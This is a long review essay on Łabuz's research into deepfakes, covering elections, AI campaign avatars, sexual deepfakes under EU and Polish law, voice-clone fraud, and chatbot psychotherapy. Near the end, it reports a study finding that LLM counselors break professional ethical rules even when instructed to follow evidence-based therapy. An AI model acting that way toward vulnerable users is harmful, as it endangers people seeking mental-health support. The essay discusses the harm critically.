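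Łabuz has not always been so cautious about elections. In his 2023 article on the AI Act, he wrote that deepfakes might in some cases "directly threaten democracy, free elections and the information ecosystem". He wrote this in August, before the Slovak vote and the search with Nehring, and was describing a risk rather than reporting an effect. His 2024 chapter is titled "Deepfakes Are Already Here and Already Changing the Game", while the title of a 2025 commentary describes the risk to elections as "apparently not" a direct one, at least for now.

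Gehringer and his co-authors argue that the danger comes from the accumulation of fakes. They think most political deepfakes are meant to smear and distract, and may keep people from voting rather than win them over. Such a fake need not look convincing if its emotional message sticks. Łabuz and Nehring had already concluded that research and media education should focus less on the technology and more on how people respond to it. They also discuss this in a companion article, *Information Apocalypse or Overblown Fears* (2024), subtitled "Shifting Away from Technology Toward Human Reactions".

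### The elections of 2024

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had already argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that concerns about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, using evidence from communication studies, cognitive science and political science. Łabuz and Nehring partly agreed, but thought it too optimistic to assume that a "breakthrough" deepfake would never come.

As far as researchers can tell, deepfakes did not decide any election in 2024. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation and the German Council on Foreign Relations examined elections in India, Mexico, South Africa, France, the United States and three German states, and found that AI had no direct influence on the outcomes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*,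 one likely reason is that it is hard to persuade large numbers of people of anything.

These findings support Łabuz and Nehring on election results, although the later researchers had the same difficulty with measurement. The findings don't settle the question of trust. The Naumann Foundation also found that AI content made it harder for voters to tell facts from fakes. *Global trend of widespread role of GenAI in national elections in 2024*, from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), reported widespread misuse. Nehring (2025) writes in *Personalising fakes* that empirical knowledge of AI disinformation and its effects remains scarce.

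This reassurance may not last. The Munich Security Conference attributed the limited harm from deepfakes in 2024 to policy guardrails, sceptical voters and the technology's shortcomings. The technology has since improved, so the last of these reasons is already out of date.

Łabuz and Nehring also surveyed the year with Alisha Butala in *The Pervasive Influence of AI on Global Political Campaigns 2024* (2025). According to Bernama's *AI's Impact On Political Campaigns* (2025), they describe how personalised messages have changed how campaigns reach voters, and warn that the same techniques can feed disinformation. The publisher's release, on Business Wire, is closer to the alarm that the 2024 study criticised. It cites the United States, which ranks third of 28 countries for polarisation and first for distrust of social media, as an example of AI propaganda deepening divisions. Such rankings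 show that a country is vulnerable, but they don't show that AI is the cause. The release also calls Doppelganger a generative AI platform, but it is a Russian influence campaign that imitates real news websites.

### Advertising and democratic debate

Politicians also make deepfakes of themselves. In the 2024 study, Łabuz and Nehring predicted that this would spread because the technology can make candidates look younger and more energetic, let them speak languages they don't know, and adapt their message to each voter. Łabuz has written three articles on the subject, each with a different co-author.

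In *Political Advertising With the Use of Deep Fakes*, Łabuz and Strnad (2025) ask whether such advertising can help deliberative democracy. They use a theory by Jane Mansbridge and colleagues, who distinguish three functions of public deliberation. As Pawelec explains them, the epistemic function is to form opinions through facts and reasons, the ethical function is to foster mutual respect among citizens, and the democratic function is to include people as equals.

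South Korea, one of their cases, shows how these can conflict. Before the presidential election of March 2022, the conservative People Power Party put an avatar called "AI Yoon" online. It had the face and voice of the party's candidate, Yoon Suk-yeol, and answered voters' questions with lines that campaign staff had written, many of them jokes. The avatar helps inclusion because more people could question it than could have met Yoon. The epistemic gain is smaller, because voters could learn the party's positions but not how Yoon himself would handle an awkward question, and they saw a livelier performer than the real candidate. As for respect, a citizen who asks a question and gets a scriptwriter's joke has not really had a conversation with the candidate, even if the avatar's name makes clear that it is artificial.

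The best argument for these campaigns is that they can reach people excluded by language. In India, AI versions of Modi's speeches in languages other than Hindi reached communities that political debate usually leaves out. Łabuz and Strnad accept that deepfakes can draw more citizens into politics this way, but argue that the technology also manipulates voters in several ways at once, which can damage the epistemic and ethical value of the debate those citizens join.

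This reply is stronger against some uses than others. A faithfully translated speech with a clear notice gives voters information they would otherwise lack, and the only false impression it gives is that the politician speaks their language. Subtitles would avoid that impression, but they don't help people who cannot read. An avatar that hides a candidate's weaknesses has no comparable benefit.

### The candidate as the Ship of Theseus

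In their 2025 article *Deep Fakes as a Tool of Political Advertising*, Łabuz and Sławomir Soczyński ask whether regulation can benefit from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about a ship whose old planks are replaced one at a time.

A candidate's image can change gradually through small edits. A campaign might remove some wrinkles from a video, then steady the voice, then correct a stammer, and later add a fluent speech in a foreign language. Each step resembles the retouching that campaigns have always done, and no single edit turns the politician into somebody else, but voters end up judging a person who does not exist. In a small example of this, Juliette de Causans asked AI to make her look better on a poster, and critics thought it had changed her face too much.

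The puzzle exposes a weakness in any rule that applies to each edit separately, since a campaign could keep every change below the threshold and still end up with a fabricated candidate. A better rule would depend on whether the difference between the original and the finished version could affect a voter's judgement. Smoother skin would rarely matter, but invented fluency or vigour might, particularly when a candidate's age is an issue. The AI Act's marking duty only partly addresses the problem, because it exempts systems that do not substantially alter the user's input, which may already have been edited.

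The comparison with the ship of Theseus is limited because the real politician still exists alongside the image and will take office if elected, whereas only the rebuilt ship is sailing once the old planks are gone. Voters need to know how much the image differs from the politician, but they don't need to settle whether it still shows the same person.

### Against the word "softfake"

Some commentators call flattering deepfakes "softfakes" to distinguish them from attacks, a term Pawelec and Łabuz reject in their 2026 article. They cover both deepfakes and less sophisticated AI images, and sort the uses into seven groups. One is multilingual outreach, as with Modi. Another is testimonials, including those attributed to dead people. In February 2024 an avatar of General Suharto, Indonesia's late former dictator, campaigned in that country's elections. A third is likeable pictures and flawless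 avatars of candidates. The others are AI conversations with voters on a politician's behalf, advertisements tailored to individuals, campaigning under real or alleged repression, and illustration, which would include many of the Argentine posters.

Pawelec and Łabuz argue that the label "soft" is wrong because many of these uses have great potential to manipulate and deceive. Personalised messages can fragment political debate, since voters who receive different promises no longer argue about the same programme. They also raise concerns about human dignity, especially that of dead people, who can't refuse to be shown endorsing someone. They fear that a harmless-sounding name will make the public and politicians indifferent and so obstruct regulation.

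In his earlier work with Nehring, Łabuz argued that an alarming word did harm, whereas here the harm is attributed to a soothing one, "softfake". The two positions are consistent because both are arguments for words that fit the actual danger. The later argument has the same gap in its evidence as the earlier one, since nobody has shown that people who read "softfake" care less about manipulation than people who read "deepfake".

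The case of Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, is the hardest to reconcile with a general condemnation of political deepfakes. His supporters used AI recordings of him to reach voters he could not address from prison. This is hard to fault if he approved the words and listeners knew the recordings were made with AI. But Gehringer and colleagues report that just before the vote, his opponents circulated fake recordings in which he discouraged people from taking part. Even a defensible use of deepfakes can make later deception easier, and listeners who had grown used to an AI-generated Khan may have found the hostile recordings more believable.

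Deepfakes can also promote a candidate without deceiving anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes "fanfakes" that rallied Donald Trump's supporters with pictures of P'Nut, a squirrel that the authorities had put down. These pictures could appeal to supporters who knew they were fake, so labelling them would change little. The objection to the term "soft" is therefore convincing for fabricated endorsements and secretly improved candidates, but much less so for openly artificial pictures.

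So far, new uses of AI seem to have brought campaigns more publicity than votes. In the United States in 2024, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and others offered voters chatbot versions of a candidate, and Shamaine Daniels, a candidate for the US House of Representatives in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic robocaller. The Social Science Research Council notes that none of these campaigns succeeded, though all received wide media coverage.

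Pawelec and Łabuz still expect AI campaigning to become normal. They want lawmakers to consider adapting the rules on political advertising. They also want parties and the industry to adopt codes of conduct, and the public to become better at recognising manipulation. Łabuz does not expect much from voluntary restraint. In a 2025 Help Net Security interview, *Political campaigns struggle to balance AI personalization and voter privacy*, he supported codes of conduct for parties but said political actors will explore any technology that gives them an advantage. He puts more weight on enforceable rules and on the platforms that amplify the content, and he wants funding for more fact-checking in the weeks before a vote.

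## Sexual deepfakes, fraud and chatbots: his work on harm to individuals

Łabuz never found an election that a deepfake had clearly decided. The harm that deepfakes do to the people they depict is much easier to show, and it dates back to the origin of the word. In *Przed waszą erą*, Łabuz (2026) recounts how in 2017 an anonymous Reddit user began posting pornographic films with the faces of famous actresses. The user's forum, "deepfakes", had almost 90,000 followers before Reddit closed it in February 2018, and hundreds of imitators carried on.

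*Dziecięca pornografia w formie deep fakes* (Łabuz, Małecki and Mika-Łabuz, 2025) cites an estimate that pornography made up as much as 98% of deepfake videos in 2023, and that about 99% of its victims were women. One celebrity may appear in thousands of videos, so the figures don't show how many victims there are.

### Why a label does not help the person depicted

Early in the book, Łabuz tells the story of Sabrina Javellana. In February 2021 she learned that somebody was posting pictures of her online that had been altered with software to remove her clothes. She had published the originals herself. Some commenters evidently knew her and added details about her private life.

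A label would have done almost nothing for her, since the commenters may have known that the pictures were fake. She was hurt because strangers and acquaintances were using her likeness sexually without her consent. Danielle Citron, whom the Berlin internet institute HIIG quotes, calls such deepfakes an "invasion of sexual privacy". The word "privacy" fits even though the picture reveals nothing true about a woman's body, because she has lost the choice of who sees her in that way. Victims therefore need rules based on consent, which the AI Act's transparency obligations do not provide.

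### What European law requires

Pawelec and Łabuz argued for such rules in an April 2025 policy paper, *Non-Consensual Sexualising Deepfakes*. According to the University of Tübingen's *Policy-Paper on sexualising deepfakes* (2025), they believe almost anyone who has shared pictures online, or privately with the eventual perpetrator, is at risk. They use Germany and Poland as case studies and treat the problem as a threat to democracy as well. Their recommendations are for lawmakers and society at large. Pawelec (2025) had already covered the legal gaps and possible remedies in an expert opinion of her own that January.

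The main European law on sexual deepfakes is Directive 2024/1385, which covers violence against women and domestic violence. Article 5(1)(b) requires member states to criminalise producing or altering material so that a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public, without that person's consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. This minimum rule doesn't cover someone who makes such an image but never shares it, though member states may go further.

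Governments have until June 2027 to put this into national law. In *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, Fedorczyk notes that many European criminal codes did not yet cover such acts, and warns of fragmentation. Just after the United States passed its Take It Down Act, Pawelec and Łabuz urged member states to act at once in an EUobserver commentary, "What Is Europe Doing About Deepfake Porn? Not Enough", according to IZEW, Tübingen's ethics centre.

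Countries have a practical reason, besides punishment, to outlaw these images quickly. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* explains that online services of every size have to act against them in countries where they are illegal. A national offence therefore also gives victims a stronger claim against the platform, which matters most when nobody can identify the perpetrator. At the time, Germany had no separate offence and its justice ministry was drafting one. AlgorithmWatch criticised the plan to prosecute only if the victim files a complaint, because this leaves the burden with her.

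The EU's planned ban on AI systems designed to generate such pornography, due to start in December 2026, targets the people who supply the tools, while the directive targets those who make and share the pictures. Victims need both, since a ban on "nudification" apps does not remove pictures that are already online.

### Polish criminal law and images of children

Since 2008, Article 202 § 4b of Poland's Criminal Code has punished anyone who produces, distributes, shows, stores or possesses pornography with a "created or processed" image of a minor taking part in a sexual act. Łabuz and colleagues agree that this covers deepfakes, including those that show no real child. They criticise the provision, as it stood in early 2025, for setting the same three-year maximum sentence for a pencil drawing as for a video that nobody can tell from a real recording.

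Article 202 §§ 3, 4 and 4a, which deal with pornographic content "with the participation of a minor", carry much higher penalties. Separating them from § 4b also creates a problem of intent. Suppose a man obtains a video that he believes shows a real child, but it is a deepfake. He did not intend to possess a created image, so he has not committed the offence in § 4b. No real child took part, so he has not completed the offence in § 4a either. Prosecutors would have to charge him with an impossible attempt under Article 13 § 2, meaning one that could not succeed because its object did not exist. The authors find this counterintuitive and needlessly complicated, and the problem grows as deepfakes improve.

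They propose to base the distinction on whether an ordinary observer could recognise the material as artificial, rather than on whether a real child took part. Recognisable fakes and drawings would stay under § 4b.

| Conduct | Real child, current law | Deepfake, current law | Indistinguishable deepfake, proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it for one's own use | 1 to 10 years | Up to 3 years | Very low penalty |
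| Making it to distribute | 2 to 15 years | Up to 3 years | Very high penalty |
| Distributing or showing it | 2 to 15 years | Up to 3 years | Very high penalty |
| Possessing or accessing others' material | 3 months to 5 years | Up to 3 years | Very high penalty, as for real material |

The case for severity is strongest for distributors. Even specialists at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks such material, could not always tell synthetic images from real ones. A convincing fake can therefore send investigators looking for a child who does not exist, which delays help for real victims. The authors also fear that large numbers of such images will make abuse seem normal. They point to the strain on the people who have to examine the images, since research links frequent exposure to violent material with symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

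The proposal for private makers is harder to defend. Someone who makes an indistinguishable deepfake for himself would face a lower penalty than someone who only views one. The rationale is that the law should judge a maker by how he made the material and a viewer by what it shows. But a maker who keeps his deepfake also possesses it, so a court would have to decide which of two very different penalties applies.

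Realism is also a poor guide to the harm done to a particular child. The paper distinguishes three kinds of victim: children whose earlier abuse is turned into new images, children whose faces are added to existing recordings of abuse, and children whose innocent photographs are used to make new material. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023, teenagers made fake nudes of girls from their school, some of them aged twelve, and shared them on WhatsApp. At least one girl faced blackmail. A clumsy fake of a named pupil may do more harm than a flawless image of a child who does not exist. The paper acknowledges that less realistic images can also victimise children, but it gives too little weight to the use of a real child's likeness, which it mentions only as a possible further factor.

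They offer two ways to make the change. Courts could reinterpret the existing text, because it refers to "content" with the participation of a minor, not to an event, and a child can "take part" in software-generated content. They cite a 2013 Supreme Court ruling on self-defence, in which the court asked whether an attack was objectively recognisable as one, even if no attack was happening. Failing that, parliament could name deepfakes expressly in §§ 3, 4 and 4a, or create a new offence.

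Amending the law is the better course. The self-defence ruling widened a protection for the accused, whereas this reading would expose the accused to up to fifteen years in prison instead of three. Parliament also added § 4b because computer-made images did not seem to fit the older wording. Before 2008 some lawyers tried a similar reading, and a leading commentary called it plainly wrong and contrary to the principle that there is no crime without a law. The paper quotes this criticism but does not convincingly answer it.

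NASK, Poland's national research institute for computer networks, recorded 2,861 items of child sexual abuse material in 2022, of which 41 involved created or processed images. The authors suspect that these figures cover only a small part of the material, because much of the trade takes place in closed groups. They also say that Polish scholars had not yet analysed the subject at length, although Niedbała, in *The Problem of Criminal Liability for Generating Pornography Using Artificial Intelligence*, had asked whether existing rules suited it.

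### Adults, and the justice ministry's task force

Łabuz and Małecki's second 2025 publication, a policy paper with Karolina Mania for the Warsaw foundation Obserwatorium Demokracji Cyfrowej, widened the subject to sexual deepfake abuse in general. Adults have no equivalent of § 4b. Bień-Węgłowska and Tuora-Schwierskott examine provisions that might apply instead, including Article 190a § 2 on impersonation, Article 191a on naked images, and Articles 212 and 216 on defamation and insult. None is a perfect fit. Article 191a, for instance, protects the image of a naked person, so a defendant can argue that the woman in the picture was never naked and the body is not hers. Defamation law is better suited to lies about someone's conduct than to pictures that everyone knows are fake.

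Łabuz sits on the justice ministry's task force on children's online safety, where he can argue for his proposals directly to the people who draft such laws, though his membership does not make those proposals government policy.

Mirosław Wróblewski (2025), the head of Poland's data protection office, also asked the digital affairs minister to consider legislation that would protect people effectively against deepfakes. Wróblewski (2026) then wrote to the Kraków police about a 17-year-old girl who had allegedly used AI to make pornography of a younger schoolmate. Long prison terms are poorly suited to cases like this one, in which the suspect is still at school, so the prevention that Łabuz and his co-authors also want becomes more urgent. They hope a clear law will make parents think harder about posting pictures of their children.

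### A book for general readers

*Przed waszą erą* places these harms in a longer history. Łabuz describes two turning points. First, recommendation algorithms replaced editors and institutions in deciding what people see. Then generative AI ended the human monopoly on making information and let anyone build a convincing alternative reality. He also describes benefits, as in the case of Sarah Ezekiel, a British woman who lost her voice to motor neurone disease after a diagnosis in 2000. In 2025 engineers rebuilt it from a few seconds of sound on an old videotape, and her children could finally hear how she used to speak.

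Voice cloning is also useful to criminals. In an extract published by Dobreprogramy as *Era deepfake'ów* (2026), Łabuz updates the "grandchild" trick, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. With a cloned voice, the grandmother hears what sounds like her grandson saying that he has had an accident, that the police are holding him and that he needs money at once. Łabuz presents this as a hypothetical scenario, but he also describes a real case. A woman he calls Anna believed she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt. The fraudsters sent her generated pictures of the actor in hospital, including one of him holding a sign declaring his love, and she transferred €830,000 for his supposed treatment. After she discovered the truth, she attempted suicide three times.

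Łabuz calls her case extreme and points out that many others never come to light because the victims are ashamed. The pictures gave the story credibility, but the fraudsters relied on the emotional dependence they had built through their messages. This supports his earlier view, with Nehring, that research should look at human reactions more than at the technology. It also suggests that a relative can guard against a cloned voice without recognising it, by hanging up and ringing the grandson's usual number. Fraud is already a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, so the legal gap is smaller than for sexualising deepfakes.

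In an interview about the book, WP Tech's *"Czyściciele AI" z traumą* (2026), Łabuz says that everyone now carries a private film studio in their pocket, and that people can no longer tell good deepfakes from reality without specialist tools. He adds that a few seconds of sound are enough to clone a voice, and that readers have only an illusory chance of recognising generated text. He bases the claim about text on a test in which people took GPT-4.5 for human in 73% of cases, but the test used conversations, so it doesn't show how well readers recognise a generated article. The interview also covers workers in poorer countries who clear disturbing material from the internet and from AI systems, and includes the accusation that technology companies profit from the harm this does to them.

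The extract and the interview both appeared on sites of the Wirtualna Polska media group. They gave the book publicity, but neither is a critical review of its argument.

### Is the book alarmist?

In 2024 Łabuz and Nehring warned that talk of an information apocalypse could itself destroy trust. According to IFSH, the German title of Łabuz's book means "The End of Reality", and the subtitle refers to the beginning of "post-reality".

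The extract on fraud is stronger evidence than the title, since publishers like dramatic titles. It reverses a verse from the Gospel of John to suggest that, in the age of AI, blessed are those who "have seen and have not believed". In 2024, he and Nehring called it irresponsible simply not to believe what a video shows. A reader who takes the new line seriously may dismiss a genuine recording of a crime, which is the damage they feared.

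In his defence, the earlier study was about elections, while the book deals largely with harm to individuals, where there are identifiable victims. Deepfakes have also improved since the earlier study. Łabuz writes that he does not want to demonise technology, that close inspection can still expose some deepfakes, and that the best detection tools succeed in more than 90% of cases. These statements are more measured than his remarks in the interview.

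The defence justifies the book's subject but not all of its language. Reporting that a woman lost €830,000 or that teenagers made fake nudes of their classmates is not alarmist, but recommending general disbelief is. General disbelief also isn't the best protection for individuals, because someone who receives an urgent request for money should check it but doesn't need to distrust the news.

### Chatbots as psychotherapists

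The book also looks at people who turn to chatbots for comfort. Łabuz expanded on this topic in a 2026 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, written with Paweł Szczęsny and Katarzyna Mika-Łabuz, a psychologist and practising psychotherapist. They assess large language models using the theory of psychodynamic psychotherapy, which looks for unconscious motives and inner conflicts behind a patient's difficulties.

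In psychodynamic theory, patients transfer feelings from earlier relationships onto the therapist, who uses these feelings and his or her own reactions to understand the patient. For example, a man who expects everyone to abandon him may start to provoke his therapist into doing so. A chatbot can describe this pattern accurately, but it has no reactions of its own to draw on. It is also available at any hour and tends to be agreeable, so he may never face the frustration that would reveal the pattern. In the book, Łabuz argues that these systems simulate empathy convincingly without being conscious, and that they still influence how users see themselves. He adds that researchers know little about the psychological effects.

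His popular article on the subject, for Spider's Web, leaves room for hope. He begins with the more than 970 million people who have mental health problems and the therapists who cannot meet the demand, then asks whether chatbots are a rescue or a dead end. Many people already use them for support. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (2026) cites an American survey of 499 people, more than 48% of whom had used language models for psychological support in the past year. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* mentions users of the companion chatbot Replika who said that it had helped them through a crisis.

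In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) worked with practitioners to identify how LLM counselors break professional rules. The violations occurred even when the researchers had instructed the models to follow an evidence-based form of therapy, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbot psychotherapists prone to serious ethical violations*. Better instructions alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

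Trials of therapy chatbots have mostly measured whether symptoms ease, and reviews that pool them point to short-term benefits. These findings are compatible with a psychodynamic objection, because a patient may feel less depressed after a month and still repeat the same destructive relationships. A chatbot could still help without the unconscious reactions of a therapist, as self-help books do for some people. Psychodynamic theory can explain why a chatbot is not a psychodynamic therapist, but trials are needed to show whether it is better than a waiting list. They would need to follow patients for longer and record harm as well as relief.
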